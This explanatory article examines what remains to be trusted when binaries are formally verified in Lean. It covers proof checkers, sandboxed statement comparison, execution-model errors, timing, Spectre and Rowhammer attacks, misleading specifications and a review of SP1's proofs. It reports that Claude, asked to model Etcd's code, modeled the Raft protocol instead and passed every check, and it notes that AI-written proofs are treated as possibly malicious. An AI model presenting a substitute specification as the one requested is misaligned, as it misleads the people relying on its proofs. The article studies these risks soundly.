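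Con-leche's proof is about its Lean code, so a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make the finished program accept a bad proof. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into Rust and prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A bad proof would then have to get past checkers built with two different compilers. Since October, Lean has included a command, `lake check --paranoid`, that runs con-leche, con-ron, Lean's official checker, nanoda and lean4lean. De Moura warns that the current method for external checkers doesn't scale to the largest AI-written proofs, which have more than ten million lines.

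In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports never having seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. The proof checker now seems a small risk compared with the other risks to a theorem about software.

#### Checking that the proof is of the right statement

A proof file can mislead people even if the checker works correctly. Its author can change what a symbol means, add an axiom or leave part of the proof unfinished. Lean accepts the word `sorry` in place of a missing proof, but gives a warning. The command `#print axioms` lists everything a theorem assumes without proof, including any `sorry` in the results it depends on.

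The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and recommends a tool called comparator for them. The user writes the intended statement in a separate file. Comparator then builds the proof in a sandbox, exports it, checks it outside the sandbox and confirms that the proved statement matches the user's. The user still has to trust the sandbox, comparator and the statement in the file. For a theorem about a binary, that statement includes every execution-model definition it refers to.

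### The execution model

A wrong rule in the execution model is often discovered because it makes a proof impossible. Suppose a model wrongly left the upper half of `rax` unchanged after a 32-bit write. The `strlen` loop begins with `xorl %eax, %eax`, so the upper half could then contain anything, and the proof that the function starts counting at 0 would fail.

The opposite mistake, a model error that lets a faulty program pass the proof, is more dangerous. Suppose the model cleared the rest of the register after a 16-bit write, which real processors don't do. If a programmer had started the loop with `xorw %ax, %ax` by mistake, the proof would still succeed. On a real processor, the upper 48 bits of `rax` would keep their old contents, and the loop would read from the wrong address. Tests against real processors find many such mistakes, but some got through in earlier x86 models.

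Processors can also depart from their manuals. In 2023, Tavis Ormandy of Google disclosed Zenbleed, a fault in AMD's Zen 2 processors that no model based on AMD's manual would have included. When the processor wrongly predicted a program's path and had to undo an instruction that clears the upper parts of vector registers, data from other programs could appear in those registers. Routines like `strcmp` use them, so the leaked data could include passwords.

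The rules for Linux are harder to test than those for instructions. A tester can choose the contents of every register before an addition, but can't easily make the kernel produce every result it can return. Testers can record the system calls of many real runs and check that the model allows each result, but if the disk was never full during those runs, the recordings won't show how `write` behaves when it is. Someone has to find such cases by reading the manual or the kernel's code. It helps that Linux's developers try hard not to change the behaviour of system calls that programs depend on.

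AI can make this worse if people don't check the formal models it writes. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers asked Claude to formally model the code that keeps copies of Etcd, a distributed database, in agreement. Claude instead modeled the published protocol, Raft, and the result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models from the leading AI systems in that test scored nearly 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real code.

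Proving the binary itself means nobody has to translate the program into Lean, because the theorem contains the program's actual bytes. Readers only have to confirm that the file on disk contains the same bytes and that the model of the machine is accurate. That model is the same for every program, so people can test it far more thoroughly than a model of one program.

### What the model leaves out

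Some attacks work without changing the result of any instruction. If a server compares a password with a stored one byte by byte and stops at the first difference, a wrong guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to reject. An attacker who can measure the time precisely can therefore find the letters one after another. For a password of eight lowercase letters, this takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses instead of 26^8, about 209 billion. Random delays force the attacker to repeat each measurement many times, but the attack is still feasible.

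A theorem about how runs end doesn't rule out this leak, because every wrong guess ends in the same permitted way. Programmers can prevent the leak by making the program execute the same instructions and access the same addresses whatever the password is. People can prove that a binary does this, but they need a theorem that compares two runs with different secrets.

A processor model that executes one instruction after another, with no cache, can't represent the Spectre attacks, published in 2018. Real processors start executing instructions before it is settled whether the program will reach them. If it doesn't, the processor discards the results, but the data it loaded may stay in the cache. Spectre attacks read secrets by measuring which memory is quick to access.

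The model also assumes that memory keeps what the program stored there. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that repeatedly reading the same rows of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows. Attackers have since used this effect, known as Rowhammer, to take over computers. Cosmic rays and ageing chips also flip bits. The theorem doesn't cover a run in which a bit flips for any of these reasons.

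### The specification

If the checker and the model are both right, the theorem is true, but it may still be about the wrong thing. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built an example on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis replaced the equation between the sum and the number with a difference that must be zero. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so the primes 3 and 3 work for every number from 6 upwards:

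```
theorem trick (n : Nat) (h : 6 ≤ n) : (3 + 3) - n = 0 := by omega
```

All six proof checkers in an online version of comparator correctly accepted Karazoupis's theorem, which is true but isn't Goldbach's conjecture. Trying 20 exposes the problem, because 3 + 3 isn't 20.

The same thing can easily happen by accident in a theorem about software. Someone who wants to state that a buffer never overflows might require that `size - used` is at least 0. With natural numbers, this is true even if the program has written 100 bytes into a buffer of 16.

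AI models make such mistakes often. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an agent's formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements compiled in 89.5% of cases but had the intended meaning in only 60.5%. In another study, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty specifications for Rust programs, so people still need to read specifications themselves.

### The SP1 case

A verification project for SP1, Succinct Labs' system for cryptographic proofs about program runs, shows several of these problems in practice. For each step of a RISC-V program, SP1 generates a row of numbers that must satisfy certain equations. If a wrong step can satisfy the equations, someone could "prove" a computation that never happened. In October 2025, Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced that they had used Lean to verify 62 instructions against the official RISC-V specification.

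Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, found complete and correct proofs for 51 of them. These were the other 11:

| Instructions | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| SLTI | the theorem's assumptions contradicted each other |
| JALR | an assumption excluded some valid inputs |
| LUI, AUIPC, LD | there was no theorem |
| LB, LBU | the proof was unfinished |
| LH, LHU, LW, LWU | the proof was unfinished and the specification was wrong |

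The theorem for SLTI, which compares a register with a constant, was vacuously true because a copying mistake made it assume that the same number in the row was both 0 and 1. The equations were right, and the intended theorem was easy to prove once someone corrected the mistake. LH and LW load two and four bytes from memory, but their theorems compared them with the specification of a one-byte load.

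SP1's implementation of the JALR instruction had a bug. JALR adds a constant to a register, sets the lowest bit of the sum to zero and jumps to the resulting address. If the sum is 1001, it should jump to 1000. SP1 didn't clear the lowest bit, so it got 1001 and rejected it because instruction addresses must be multiples of 4. The theorem assumed that the sum was already a multiple of 4, so it didn't apply to this case. The project had only set out to show that SP1 never accepts a wrong step, and this bug made SP1 reject a correct one. An attacker might have used the bug to stop the system from producing proofs, but not to forge one. Succinct fixed it in the next release.

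None of these problems came from a fault in Lean, and no single check would have found them all. An ordinary test suite for RISC-V processors exposed the JALR bug. An AI agent found the problems with SLTI and the load instructions by listing every theorem's assumptions and conclusion and comparing them with the RISC-V specification. `#print axioms` would have revealed the unfinished proofs.

Gunton recommends stating a few theorems about the whole system instead of many about its parts, because readers can't easily tell what the smaller theorems prove together. Leip's theorem has this form. If the proof had skipped an instruction that the program executes after reaching `main`, the theorem about the complete run couldn't have been proved, whereas SP1 was missing theorems with no visible sign of it. A theorem about a complete run can still have contradictory assumptions, in which case it guarantees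 nothing about any part of the run.

### Is the remaining trust manageable?

Keles considers binary verification a great example of reducing what people have to trust, but thinks it solves only a small part of the problem. The models of the machine and of a Linux process are still large and need checking. A person can easily confirm a bug report because it shows one case in which the program fails, but a proof is a claim about every case, and one mistake in a definition can make it worthless.

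Keles also thinks that the old ways of establishing trust no longer work. When researchers announced that they had verified CompCert or seL4, others could assume that the theorem was worth having because the work had taken years, reviewers had examined it, and the researchers' reputations depended on it. People later found bugs in both, though. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" a thousandfold, to far more than reviewers can examine. Keles therefore wants people to stop using that phrase and instead name the properties they have verified and everything they had to trust.

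Tolmach and Klaus, who work at the verification company Runtime Verification, make the related argument that with AI, a proof takes little work once someone has decided what to prove and what to assume, so those decisions are now the difficult part. For a queue that several threads share, for example, someone has to decide whether to prove that it never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or something else. They also have to decide whether requests for memory can fail.

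Leip answers that reviewers need to check the proof checker and the model only once, and that the statements are short. For example, if the model had 20,000 lines and each program needed 500 lines of its own statements, reviewers would read 20,500 lines for a single program. For 100 programs, they would read an average of 700 lines per program.

Chaudhuri and colleagues' project supports the point about length, but comparing the trusted part with the proofs makes the trusted part look a little better than it should, because nobody would read the proofs. It matters more whether people can read the trusted part carefully. Short statements can also depend on long definitions. Xena gives the example of a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, whose statement alone relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's mathematics library.

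Zellic and V12 would have to extend their model to cover threads, dynamic linking or more system calls, and each extension would need new tests. An extension can also change what older theorems permit. Still, the work of maintaining the model grows with the number of features it covers, which is much smaller than the number of programs that use them.

The work of writing and checking statements grows with the number of programs, but it stays small for a property like "never crashes", which has the same wording for every program. Anthropic's 239 theorems relied on this shared wording. For a property like "only the right password gets the answer `yes`", someone who understands the program has to write and check a new statement each time, and working on the binary doesn't make that any easier.
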